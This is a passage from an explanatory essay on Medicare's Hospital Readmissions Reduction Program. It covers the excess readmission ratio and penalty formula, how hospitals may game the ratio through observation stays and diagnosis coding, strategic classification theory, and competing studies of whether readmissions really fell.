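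log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a_h* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance that the patient returns within 30 days. The *x*'s describe the patient, including age and the illnesses in Medicare's billing records, and the *b*'s are weights that apply to every hospital. The term *a_h* is specific to hospital *h* and is higher if its patients return more often than similar patients at other hospitals. "Hierarchical" means that the model treats the hospitals' terms as draws from a common distribution. This pulls the estimate for a hospital with few patients toward the average, because a few readmissions may be due to chance.

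CMS then adds up the patients' chances of readmission twice. The first total uses the term for an average hospital and gives the "expected" readmissions. The second uses the hospital's own term and gives the "predicted" readmissions. The excess readmission ratio is predicted readmissions divided by expected readmissions. For example, if a patient would have a 20% chance of readmission after treatment at an average hospital, the chance would be 22% at a hospital whose term is 0.12 higher. If all that hospital's patients were like this one, its ratio would be 1.10.

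MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the second total more simply in *Refining the hospital readmissions reduction program*, as a weighted average of the hospital's actual readmissions and the national rate. For example, a hospital might treat 1,000 heart failure patients a year and have 225 return, when an average hospital treating the same patients would have 200 return. If the hospital's own record has a weight of 0.8, the modelled number is 0.8 × 225 + 0.2 × 200 = 220, and the ratio is again 1.10.

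### From the ratio to the payment cut

CMS originally compared hospitals with the national average. Since fiscal year 2019, it has sorted them into five peer groups by their share of patients who have both Medicare and full Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. A hospital's ratio now counts as excessive only if it is above its group's median.

The formula in eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, the online text of the federal regulations, amounts to

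cut = the smaller of 3% and the sum over conditions of *N* × *s* × max(0, *R* − *M*).

For each condition, *s* is that condition's share of the hospital's base Medicare payments, *R* is the hospital's ratio and *M* is the peer-group median. The adjustment *N* keeps Medicare's total savings the same as they would be without peer groups, and the example below sets it to 1. Base payments exclude extras such as money for training doctors.

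Suppose the invented hospital receives $100 million a year in base payments:

| Condition | Share of payments | Ratio | Peer median | Contribution to the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 10% | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.0% |
| Hip and knee replacement | 5% | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| Pneumonia | 8% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 |

CMS cuts the base payment for every traditional Medicare inpatient by the total, 1.2%, including patients with broken arms or kidney stones, so the hospital loses $1.2 million. Its good result for pneumonia earns no bonus and doesn't offset the penalties for the other two conditions. If its heart failure ratio were 1.30, that condition alone would bring the cut to the 3% cap, and further readmissions would not increase the penalty. Gupta reports that fewer than 5% of hospitals reached the cap in 2015.

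The hospital has 30 days to check CMS's calculations before they take effect. It can't use this period to correct the underlying bills, and the regulation rules out any appeal against the formula.

The penalty is much larger than the cost of the extra readmissions. If Medicare pays $10,000 for a heart failure stay, 20 excess readmissions cost about $200,000, but the heart failure part of the penalty is $1 million, five times as much. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) shows that this multiplier is roughly 1 divided by the national readmission rate, so it is 5 for a condition with a 20% rate, as in this example, and 25 for hip and knee replacement if 4% of those patients are readmitted. MedPAC warns that larger multipliers increase the risk of distorting clinical decisions.

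The penalty also doesn't shrink when every hospital improves. If readmissions fell by 10% everywhere, the invented hospital's modelled number would drop from 220 to 198 and its expected number from 200 to 180. The ratio would still be 1.10 and the heart failure penalty $1 million. The benchmark comes from data that the penalty may have changed, much as a retrained model is trained on outcomes that the earlier version influenced.

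### How far this resembles an oracle

CMS's regression only outputs a number. It has no goals, and CMS fits it to past records without rewarding it for influencing anyone. Any harm it causes must therefore come from how people use the number.

Medicare's readmission model is a weaker example of a prediction. The readmissions that CMS calls "predicted" are an estimate of how the hospital did with patients it discharged long ago, and MedPAC prefers to call them "adjusted actual" readmissions. Unlike a published forecast that a bank will fail, which can change whether it does, a ratio published in 2026 can't change how many patients came back in 2024. It can only affect the treatment of later patients, who will count toward later ratios. Hospitals also know the formula in advance and can respond before they receive any ratio. The data change mainly because of the scoring rule, and any single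 answer from the model has little effect.

The rule influences hospitals mostly through the financial penalty, which Congress could abolish without changing the model. CMS also publishes the ratios, which may affect a hospital's reputation. A hospital benefits from a low ratio whether or not it is accurate, whereas a patient who asks about a diagnosis usually wants the truth. HRRP is therefore better evidence about answers that determine somebody's income than about answers people seek as advice.

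### What a hospital can do about its ratio

A hospital can lower its ratio by reducing the readmissions that count or by raising the number expected. Better care can reduce readmissions, for example by checking a patient's medicines before discharge, explaining the treatment, and arranging an early follow-up appointment. But the hospital can also admit fewer of the patients who return, for instance by treating them in the emergency department and sending them home, or by keeping them under observation. It can raise the expected number by recording more of its patients' illnesses, because the model then predicts that those patients are more likely to return.

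In the invented hospital, three of these responses would remove the heart failure penalty:

| Response | Patients who return | Readmissions counted | Readmissions expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 225 | 200 | 1.10 |
| Better care | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Observation stays for 25 returning patients | 225 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| More diagnoses recorded | 225 | 225 | 225 | 1.00 |

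Only better care reduces the number of patients who come back. The alternatives aren't necessarily dishonest, since some returning patients don't need a full admission and some of the added diagnoses may be illnesses the hospital used to leave out. Recording more diagnoses also helps a hospital only if it does so more than others, because if every hospital did the same, CMS's next regression would assign less risk to each diagnosis.

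The hospital could also pay the penalty instead of trying to reduce readmissions. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, argue that a hospital will try only if doing so costs less than the penalty, and they doubt that it often does. Hospitals struggle to predict which patients will return for avoidable reasons. About two-thirds of readmissions happen more than a week after discharge, when the outcome depends more on patients and their other doctors. It is also unclear which interventions work. In one review they quote, only 5 of 16 randomised trials found a significant reduction in readmissions.

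Each readmission the invented hospital avoids lowers the modelled number by 0.8 and the penalty by $40,000. If a follow-up service costs $500 for each of the 1,000 heart failure patients, it must prevent 13 readmissions to pay for itself, even ignoring the $10,000 Medicare payment the hospital would lose for each one. Ziedan and Kaestner cite a MedPAC estimate that 11% of readmissions are potentially preventable. That would be about 25 of this hospital's 225, so the service would have to prevent about half of the preventable readmissions to break even.

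A hospital might also try to attract patients who are healthier than their records suggest. Ziedan looked for this in earlier work and found no evidence that the mix of patients changed with a hospital's penalties.

### When a score leads to real improvement

Economists had studied this kind of choice long before HRRP. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

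In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and receives

pay = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …,

where *β* is a fixed wage, each *x* is a measured result and each *α* is the reward for one more unit of it. If the worker's cost depends only on total effort, a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. Rewarding a task is therefore less worthwhile when the tasks that compete with it are hard to measure. In some cases every *α* should be zero, and the employer should pay a fixed wage even though a good measure of one task is available.

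The invented hospital gains $40,000 for each heart failure readmission it avoids. HRRP pays nothing for shorter waits or for better treatment of illnesses outside the list, although these may need the same nurses. But a separate Medicare programme rewards hospitals for lower death rates in five of the six conditions, among other things.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider measures that people can improve without doing the intended work, such as when a South Carolina teacher was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test. An employer can weaken the reward or restrict the unwanted activity. Medicare could, for example, count observation stays as readmissions, so that relabelling a stay would no longer lower a hospital's readmission count.

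Computer scientists study similar problems under the name strategic classification. According to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), Hardt and others formalised the subject in 2016 as a game. An institution announces how it will score people, who then spend effort or money to change the features it sees. The original game assumed that these changes never affect the quality the institution cares about, so every response was gaming, meaning an attempt to raise a score without improving that quality.

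Later models allow for real improvement. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), a person can put effort into activities that each improve some of the features an evaluator sees. For instance, studying and cheating can both raise a test score. If cheating produces features at least as good with less effort, a rule based only on those features can't get a self-interested student to study.

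Time can make improvement more attractive. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers a person whom an institution scores repeatedly and whose improvements partly last from one round to the next. Let *c*⁺ be the cost of raising the score by one unit through improvement and *c*⁻ the cost of doing so through gaming. The person will never choose improvement, whatever thresholds the institution sets, if

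(1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺ > *c*⁻.

The numbers *β* and *γ*, both between 0 and 1, represent how much the person values the future and how much of an improvement lasts. (This *β* is not the fixed wage above.) Suppose avoiding a readmission through better care costs a hospital $20,000, while keeping a returning patient under observation costs $8,000. Observation is cheaper in a single round, but a new discharge system keeps working, while the hospital must arrange each observation stay afresh. If *β* is 0.9 and *γ* is 0.8, the effective cost of improvement falls to $5,600, which makes better care cheaper than observation.

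The size of the penalty doesn't appear in this condition. Doubling it would make both responses more worthwhile without changing which is cheaper. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reports a similar result for a model with a pass mark, where moving the mark changes who responds but the overall pattern of improvement and gaming depends on the cost and effectiveness of each. People close to the mark in that model prefer manipulation, which is cheap but may fail, to improvement, which is reliable but costly. HRRP has no such pass mark, since the penalty grows gradually above the median. Still, a hospital that is only three readmissions over might find it easier to keep three patients under observation than to reorganise its discharges.

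The choice of features in the score also matters. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) argues that scores based on causes of the outcome can encourage improvement, while scores based on correlates risk gaming. Adding a diagnosis to a patient's record, for example, changes the expected number of readmissions but not the patient's health. CMS still has to account for diagnoses, because otherwise hospitals that treat the sickest patients would pay the most, and the easiest way for a hospital to improve its ratio would be to avoid those patients.

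### Why the same hospitals keep paying

Risk adjustment can only correct for what is in the records. Suppose many of a hospital's patients live alone, which the records don't show, so that 22% would be readmitted even after excellent care, while the model expects 20%. The hospital will appear to have about 10% too many readmissions every year until its patients or the model change.

Ziedan and Kaestner think that unmeasured differences like this largely determine which hospitals are penalized. CMS's models explain relatively little of the variation in readmissions for some conditions. Over the first five years of HRRP, according to a study they cite, 53% of hospitals paid a penalty every year and 11% never did. They argue that if risk adjustment were fair and the penalty effective, poorly performing hospitals would catch up, the ratios would converge, and the penalties would become more random.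 They report that the ratios did not converge and the penalties did not become more random.

Persistent penalties don't prove that the risk adjustment is faulty, because bad care can also persist. Some of the persistence was automatic, because each penalty used three years of data, including two that the previous penalty had also used. But the first and fifth penalties had no data in common, so the overlap can't fully explain the persistence.

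Ziedan and Kaestner overlook the size of the penalty when they conclude that a hospital has little incentive to change if changing hardly affects its chance of being penalized. A hospital that is certain to pay still saves money with each readmission it avoids, unless its penalty would exceed the 3% cap. The incentive is weakest for hospitals well below their peer medians, because HRRP gives them nothing for improving further.

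### When healthier patients leave the data

Some unmeasured differences come from which patients HRRP counts. Until fiscal 2027, it counted only patients in traditional Medicare, not those in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that Medicare pays for. The share of people on Medicare who are in these plans rose from 19% in 2007 to 54% in 2025. People in these plans tend to be healthier than those in traditional Medicare, even when their recorded illnesses are the same.

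Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with identical records. Half of them are sturdy, with a 15% chance of being readmitted, and half are frail, with a 25% chance, so the average is 20%. If 300 of the sturdy patients join private plans, the average among the remaining 700 rises to about 22%. If the model still predicts 20%, the hospital now appears to be doing worse, though its care is the same.

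Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, estimated how much this distorts the penalties at 3,203 hospitals over fiscal years 2019 to 2022. They measured how the excess readmission ratios varied with the share of a hospital's admissions that came from private plans, controlling for features such as hospital size and county poverty. Then they removed that part of the variation and recalculated every penalty.

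With this correction, the fifth of hospitals with the smallest private-plan share would pay $30,736 more a year on average, and the fifth with the largest share would pay $26,915 less. Effects on individual hospitals varied widely. In total, about $297 million a year would move between hospitals, more than half of all the penalties. Peer groups didn't reduce the problem, because a hospital's share of patients on Medicaid is only loosely related to its share in private plans. Without peer groups, the total was $284 million.

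The estimate depends on treating the private-plan share as a sign of how ill the remaining patients are. If hospitals with many private-plan patients also give worse care, in ways the controls miss, the correction would wrongly attribute some effects of bad care to patients' illness. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish cause and effect. They also had to extrapolate hospital spending for 2021 and 2022. However, they think imperfect measurement made their estimates too low.

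### The penalty in fiscal 2027

In fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, Medicare is penalising 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, up from 2,304, or 78%, the year before, according to *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Parduhn, 2026). CMS compares hospitals with a median, but far more than half are penalised because a worse-than-median result on any one of six measures is enough. If hospitals had an independent 50% chance of a bad result on each measure, 98% would be penalised. Most of the cuts are small. Before the final figures were available, CMS estimated that penalties would average 0.48% of the affected hospitals' payments, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a guide to the new rules from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers.

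These penalties are the first to use data on Medicare Advantage patients, and they draw on two years of data instead of three. Medicare Advantage patients now affect a hospital's ratio, but CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* indicates that the payment shares in the formula still come from traditional Medicare alone. Chopra and colleagues expect the wider data to reduce the distortion they found, but they caution that Medicare Advantage records are less complete and coded differently, and that two years of data may give noisier results than three. The small rise in the number of penalised hospitals doesn't show whether CMS is now penalising the right ones.

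CMS will next add sepsis as a seventh condition, and sepsis readmissions will affect payments from fiscal 2030 (*FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). CMS had proposed to start in fiscal 2029 but delayed the change in its final rule of July 31, 2026. HFMA puts the extra savings for Medicare at about $170 million, or $63,500 for each penalised hospital. The sepsis model adjusts for signs of severe infection but not for complications that develop during the stay, which the hospital may have caused.

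In fiscal 2028 and 2029, hospitals will receive confidential reports of their sepsis results and the penalty they would have paid, but those results won't affect their payments in those years. This won't be a clean test of how the model's answers alone affect hospitals, because the first real sepsis penalties will depend on patients treated between July 2026 and June 2028, including some whom hospitals are already treating.

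## Whether readmissions fell or were counted differently

Readmissions of older Medicare patients fell between 2007 and 2015, and they fell fastest just after Congress created HRRP in March 2010. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman et al., 2016) measured the fall at 3,387 hospitals. HRRP at first covered only heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for these "targeted" conditions and from 15.3% to 13.1% for others.

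| Period | Monthly change, targeted conditions | Monthly change, other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law (October 2007 to March 2010) | −0.017 points | −0.008 points |
| After the law, before penalties (April 2010 to September 2012) | −0.103 points | −0.061 points |
| After penalties began (October 2012 to May 2015) | −0.005 points | −0.004 points |

The readmission rate for targeted conditions fell by 0.103 percentage points a month, or about three points in total, in the 30 months before any hospital paid a penalty, and then hardly changed. Hospitals had a reason to act early because CMS based the first penalties on patients discharged from 2008 to 2011. Zuckerman and colleagues thought hospitals had probably responded to the law, but acknowledged that a study of trends couldn't prove it.

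Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that observation stays could not explain much of the fall in readmissions. Critics suspected that hospitals were keeping returning patients under observation instead of readmitting them. The share of targeted patients with an observation stay in the 30 days after discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%, but it had been rising steadily since before the law, and hospitals where it rose more did not cut readmissions more (the correlation was −0.03).

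That conclusion depends heavily on the correlation, because the 2.1-point rise is more than half the size of the 3.7-point fall. The average hospital had only about 25 targeted stays a month, so chance variation could have hidden a real link.

### How an observation stay changes the rate

An observation stay can disappear from the top of the readmission rate, from the bottom, or from both. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients for pneumonia and 20 of them come back within 30 days:

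| How the hospital bills the stays | Readmissions counted | First stays counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as inpatient stays | 20 | 100 | 20.0% |
| 4 of the return visits as observation | 16 | 100 | 16.0% |
| 10 first stays as observation, 4 of those patients return | 16 | 90 | 17.8% |
| 10 first stays as observation, 1 of those patients returns | 19 | 90 | 21.1% |

The same 20 people come back in every row. Billing return visits as observation always lowers the readmission rate. Billing first stays as observation removes both those stays and any returns that follow them from the count, so it can raise or lower the rate, depending on how likely those patients were to return.

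Zuckerman and colleagues looked at observation stays only among the return visits. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, also included them among the first stays. They used a 20% sample of Medicare bills, covering 8.9 million hospital stays, and compared the 15 months before the law with the period from October 2012 to the end of 2015.

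They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. When they counted only inpatient stays, readmissions fell by 1.48 percentage points for targeted conditions and by 1.13 points for a group of other conditions. The difference, −0.35 points, is the estimated effect of HRRP, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

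| Stays counted | Change, targeted conditions | Change, other conditions | Estimated effect of HRRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Observation stays included among returns | −0.72 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Observation stays included among first stays and returns | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

Counting all observation stays eliminates more than half of the fall in readmissions for targeted conditions. The estimated effect of HRRP changes sign and is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.33).

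In the middle row, counting observation stays among the returns halves the fall for targeted conditions, but it shrinks the fall for other conditions by nearly as much, so the difference between them barely changes. The difference disappears only when first stays under observation count too. Among the other conditions, observation stays grew from 14% to 21% of all first stays. Observation patients return less often than inpatients (about 14% of the time, compared with 19%), so their growing share lowered the group's average. Judging by the paper's figures, this change in the mix produced about half of the 0.76-point fall.

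Whether the change in the mix should count depends on what hospitals would once have done with the extra observation patients. If hospitals would have admitted them as inpatients, leaving them out distorts the comparison. If hospitals would have sent them home from the emergency department, including them makes the comparison group appear to improve more than it did. Sabbatini and colleagues repeated the analysis using only comparison conditions for which observation stays were uncommon and got nearly identical results, which makes the second possibility less worrying.

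Readmissions for targeted conditions began to fall faster after the law, by an extra 0.4 points a year, whether or not observation stays are counted. Observation stays had been growing all along, so they can explain a gradual change in the rate but not a sudden one in 2010.

### Why observation stays became more common

If hospitals used observation stays to escape the penalty, those stays should have grown faster for targeted conditions than for comparison conditions. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), largely the same team as Sabbatini's, tested this in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, using 7.2 million hospital stays. Observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of stays for targeted conditions, and from 4.2% to 5.8% for comparison conditions. After penalties began, the observation share grew only 0.02 percentage points a month faster for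 targeted conditions.

They found no significant difference for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which CMS added to HRRP later. The results also did not depend on whether a hospital had paid a penalty in 2013.

Wright and colleagues think payment audits are a more likely cause. Medicare hires contractors to look for overpayments, and they focused on short inpatient stays that they thought hospitals should have billed as observation. Medicare expanded the audits nationally in 2009, shortly before the law that created HRRP. In fiscal 2013 the auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments, while HRRP penalties totaled $521 million in fiscal 2022. The audits also covered all conditions, which would explain why observation grew for both targeted and comparison conditions.

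They also argue that hospitals would lose far more than they saved by using observation systematically to avoid penalties. Billing a stay as observation can cut the payment by more than 75%, while the average hospital's penalty in 2018 was only $217,000. This argument is weaker because a hospital does not have to reclassify every stay. The invented hospital in the previous section saved $40,000 in penalties for each heart failure readmission it avoided, so it would gain by reclassifying one even if it lost the whole $10,000 payment. The similar growth for conditions with no penalty is better evidence that few hospitals reclassified stays to avoid penalties.

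Observation care was also spreading before HRRP existed. *Use of Observation Care in US Emergency Departments, 2001 to 2008* found a nearly fourfold increase over those years. In 2007, CMS began paying for observation of patients with any condition, having previously covered only three. Similar changes affected children, whom HRRP doesn't cover. According to *Trends in Preventable Hospitalization Rates for Children*, potentially preventable hospital stays fell considerably in six states when researchers counted only inpatient stays. When they added observation stays, the decrease was smaller, and in some cases stays increased.

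The findings of Sabbatini's team and Wright's team are therefore compatible. Observation stays made the official readmission rate look better than what patients experienced, but most of the growth in these stays would probably have happened without HRRP. In performative prediction terms, the data changed mainly for reasons unrelated to the model. Someone who watched only the official rate could still have credited the penalty with the improvement.

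Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023) reach much the same view in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*. They blame CMS's billing rules for the problem and see no widespread misuse by hospitals. They report that nearly one in five returns to hospital within 30 days for HRRP conditions goes uncounted because the first stay, the return or both were under observation. They also cite a study in which total returns rose once researchers included emergency visits and observation stays.

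The obvious remedy is to count observation stays. CMS would then treat them as inpatient stays when it calculates penalties but pay for them as cheaper outpatient care, and Sheehy and colleagues expect hospitals to object.

### Looking for a jump at day 30

HRRP counts only readmissions within 30 days of discharge, which gives researchers another way to detect deliberate relabelling. A hospital can avoid a counted readmission by keeping a returning patient under observation, but it no longer has this incentive after day 30. Patients who return on day 30 and day 31 should be much alike, so researchers can use a regression discontinuity design, as in the Wisconsin dropout study, and look for a sudden change at the limit in the share of returning patients kept under observation.

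Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2017), in *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, applied this method to 19,815 observation stays at 419 hospitals after treatment for heart failure. If hospitals were stretching observation stays to avoid readmissions, stays just before the limit should have been longer. Overall, they were not significantly longer. At hospitals that had escaped the penalty, they were about an hour longer, but the difference was not significant in other statistical models.

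The same team then studied whether hospitals put returning patients under observation instead of readmitting them. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program On Readmission* (2018) found no evidence of this overall. Wright and colleagues report an exception, again among hospitals without a penalty, which used observation significantly more just before the limit than just after it. These hospitals may have escaped the penalty partly by using observation, or the pattern may be a chance result in a subgroup.

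A jump would appear only if staff paid attention to how many days had passed. If a hospital kept more returning patients under observation regardless of the day, its figures would look the same on both sides of the limit. The method therefore provides little evidence about a general change in policy.

### More room for diagnoses on the claim form

Observation stays affect the raw count of readmissions. The risk adjustment also changed, at an awkward time for measuring the program's effect. Until the end of 2010, a hospital could list only nine or ten diagnoses on a Medicare claim. From January 2011, a new electronic format allowed 25. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) found in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* that 81% of admissions in November 2010 had nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, only 15% did, and 70% had eleven or more.

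Longer lists make patients look sicker, which lowers the adjusted readmission rate. Ody and colleagues calculated each month's rate as

adjusted rate = long-run average × (actual rate ÷ rate predicted from patients' diagnoses).

Suppose the long-run average, the actual rate and the predicted rate are all 20%. The adjusted rate is then also 20%. If the new form raises the predicted rate to 22%, the adjusted rate drops to about 18.2%, although just as many patients return.

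To remove this effect, the researchers recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. The two versions were almost identical until December 2010 and then diverged. With all diagnoses included, readmissions fell 1.04 points a year faster between the law and the first penalties than before the law. With nine diagnoses, they fell only 0.54 points a year faster, so the acceleration was 48% smaller. Over 30 months, that still leaves a fall of about 1.35 points beyond the earlier trend. Sabbatini and colleagues also used only nine diagnoses, so the part of the fall they attributed to observation stays is in addition to the part due to the extra diagnoses.

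Hospitals probably didn't record the extra diagnoses to avoid penalties. HRRP's risk adjustment relies largely on diagnoses from the year before the targeted stay, so a hospital would have had to exaggerate them before it knew which patients would later have a targeted stay. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) examined 48 million discharges and found that the number of recorded conditions jumped by about 18% on January 1, 2011. The jump was almost the same for targeted and untargeted diagnoses.

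Some of the added diagnoses also contained real information. Including recorded conditions in a model predicting readmission raised its AUC by 3.8 percentage points before the change and by 4.7 afterwards.

Sukul and colleagues did find one pattern that could reflect an effort to improve scores under HRRP. After hospitals qualified for federal payments for using electronic records, they recorded more conditions for patients with targeted diagnoses but slightly fewer for others. However, another measure of severity moved in the opposite direction.

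The new form was a bigger problem for researchers than for CMS because researchers were comparing the years before 2011 with the years after it. Extra diagnoses lower a hospital's CMS penalty only if the hospital adds more than others do.

Ody and colleagues identified another problem with earlier comparisons. Targeted conditions started with higher readmission rates, so an equal percentage fall produces a larger fall in points. In Zuckerman's data, rates fell by 3.7 points for targeted conditions and 2.2 points for others, but as percentages the falls were 17% and 14%. After correcting for both the new form and the different starting rates, Ody and colleagues could no longer distinguish the fall for targeted conditions from the fall in either of two comparison groups. They concluded that HRRP either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as earlier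 studies had suggested.

### Regression to the mean

Chance also complicates studies that compare penalized and unpenalized hospitals. If 100 patients each have a 20% chance of returning, a hospital will typically see between 16 and 24 of them again. A hospital that happens to see 27 will probably see fewer the next year, even if its care stays the same. This tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones is called regression to the mean. Since penalties go to hospitals with high readmissions, readmissions at those hospitals would tend to fall afterwards even if the penalty did nothing.

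*Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* estimated this effect from 2016 to 2019. The effect could explain 35% to 48% of the improvement in excess readmission ratios at hospitals with an incentive to improve, depending on the condition. For hip and knee surgery, the average ratio at these hospitals fell by 0.104, and chance could account for 0.036 of that.

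More than half of the improvement therefore came from something else. Regression to the mean also can't explain why the national average fell, because bad luck at some hospitals roughly cancels out good luck at others.

### Gupta's estimate: better care and fewer admissions

Gupta estimated that hospitals' responses to the penalty produced two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. About half of that, or a third of the total fall, came from better care. The rest came from selective admission, meaning that hospitals became less willing to admit patients who returned.

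To get this estimate, Gupta used each hospital's readmission rate in 2006 and 2007, well before the law, to predict its exposure to the penalty. Hospitals with high rates in those years were more likely to pay a penalty later. Gupta then checked whether they reduced readmissions more than the less exposed hospitals, which had less reason to respond. This method, called an instrumental variables design, works only if readmissions at the two groups of hospitals would have changed in parallel without the penalty.

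To separate selective admission from better care, Gupta looked at patients who had already come back to the hospital. Hospitals became less likely to admit these patients only when admitting them could lead to a penalty.

Other evidence points to selective admission. Hsuan, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, studied 9.9 million patients and linked HRRP to a 1.4% decrease in readmissions among discharged patients who returned to an emergency department. The decrease was 1.2% even for symptoms that usually require admission. This is consistent with Wright's finding about observation stays, because emergency doctors can also treat patients and send them home.

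A hospital might also discourage its former patients from coming back to it. This would not help its score, since CMS counts returns to any hospital. But returns to other hospitals did increase after HRRP began. Islam, Morshed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies*, used California records from 2010 to 2014 to test whether HRRP caused the increase, and found that it did not. Their paper replaces a version that the journal retracted because of an error in its statistical tests.

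### Ziedan and Kaestner's estimate: little effect

Ziedan and Kaestner doubt that hospitals with high and low readmission rates would have changed in parallel without the penalty. When they used a method close to Gupta's, they got an estimate that a penalty reduced heart attack readmissions by 22%. If 27% of readmissions are preventable, as one review they cite estimates, hospitals would have had to prevent about four-fifths of the preventable ones. If MedPAC's figure of 11% is right, the estimated reduction is twice the largest one possible.

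They also checked the years before 2012, when the method should have found no effect. It found none for pneumonia, but it did find one for heart attack and heart failure. Simpler comparisons of hospitals with and without penalties had a similar flaw, since the two groups had been diverging since 2008. An early response to the law might explain differences in 2010 and 2011, but not in 2008.

Their own method, a regression-kink design, uses the shape of the penalty formula. In the first round, a hospital with an excess readmission ratio of 1 or less paid nothing, and above 1 the penalty rose with the ratio. If the penalty works, the relationship between a hospital's ratio and its later readmissions should bend at exactly that point. In simplified form,

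later readmission rate = *a* + *bR* + *c* × max(0, *R* − 1),

where *R* is the ratio that determined the first penalty. The number *b* is positive if hospitals with high ratios tend to keep having more readmissions. The penalty's effect is *c*, which should be negative.

For example, suppose hospitals with ratios of 0.9 and 1.0 later readmit 18% and 20% of their patients. If the penalty has no effect, hospitals with a ratio of 1.1 should readmit about 22%. If they readmit only 21%, the slope of the line falls from 20 to 10 above a ratio of 1.0, so *c* is −10.

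Ziedan and Kaestner found no bend statistically significant at the 5% level for any of the three conditions. For heart attack, the estimates had the wrong sign. They also tried placing the bend at other ratios, in case hospitals just below 1 were cutting readmissions for fear of a future penalty, but no other position fitted the data better.

Heart failure is a partial exception. The estimate for 2014 was large and close to statistically significant, and it implied that the maximum first-round penalty, 1% of Medicare payments, would cut the readmission rate by 4.3 percentage points. At the average heart failure penalty, the effect would be about 0.9 points. Ziedan and Kaestner call this small, but the total fall that Sabbatini's team measured for the three targeted conditions was 1.48 points before they included observation stays. The heart failure estimate is too imprecise either to show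 that the penalty worked or to rule out a worthwhile effect.

Each test included only hospitals with no penalty for the other two conditions. This left out about 65% of penalized hospitals, including all those with poor results on more than one condition.

### Why the designs disagree

Gupta compares hospitals that had very different readmission rates years before the law, while Ziedan and Kaestner look for a change in slope where the penalty starts. Gupta's method could show a large effect and theirs almost none for at least two reasons.

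Managers may have responded to a general sense of risk. A hospital with a long history of high readmissions might have hired discharge nurses as soon as the law passed, without knowing its exact ratio. Managers at hospitals with ratios of 0.98 and 1.02 would then have felt much the same pressure, so the line would not bend at 1, and Gupta's estimate would be closer to the truth. The timing offers some support, because most of the fall in readmissions came before October 2012, while Ziedan and Kaestner measured the penalty's effect from August 2011 onward, after hospitals had learned their first results.

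The other possibility is that hospitals with high rates in 2006 and 2007 would have improved anyway, partly through regression to the mean. In that case, Gupta's method would overstate the penalty's effect by including improvement it did not cause, and the kink design would be correct in showing no effect. The early differences that Ziedan and Kaestner found for heart attack and heart failure favour this explanation.

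The size of the incentive might help decide between these explanations. Hospitals with more Medicare patients had more money at stake, so they should have improved more if the penalty was driving the fall. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no such pattern for any of the three original conditions. But according to MedPAC, hospital administrators have reported that HRRP had a "great impact" on their efforts to reduce readmissions. Both could be true if the efforts didn't work, or if managers cared about their hospital's reputation as well as the money.

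Neither method can measure an effect that was the same everywhere. Suppose HRRP led every hospital to improve its discharge planning, and readmission rates fell by one percentage point for all conditions. Comparisons between hospitals or between conditions would show no effect, because every group improved equally. The data would look the same if HRRP did nothing and better outpatient care lowered readmission rates by one point everywhere. In both cases, a researcher using a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop to HRRP.

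Evidence from outside HRRP makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Sabbatini and colleagues found that readmissions for targeted conditions fell by about half a point more at hospitals exempt from the penalty than at hospitals subject to it. They also cite a study showing that heart failure readmissions fell about as much in Canada, which had no similar programme. The exempt hospitals are an imperfect comparison because many are small and rural, and HRRP may have influenced them too, though it is less likely to have influenced hospitals in Canada.

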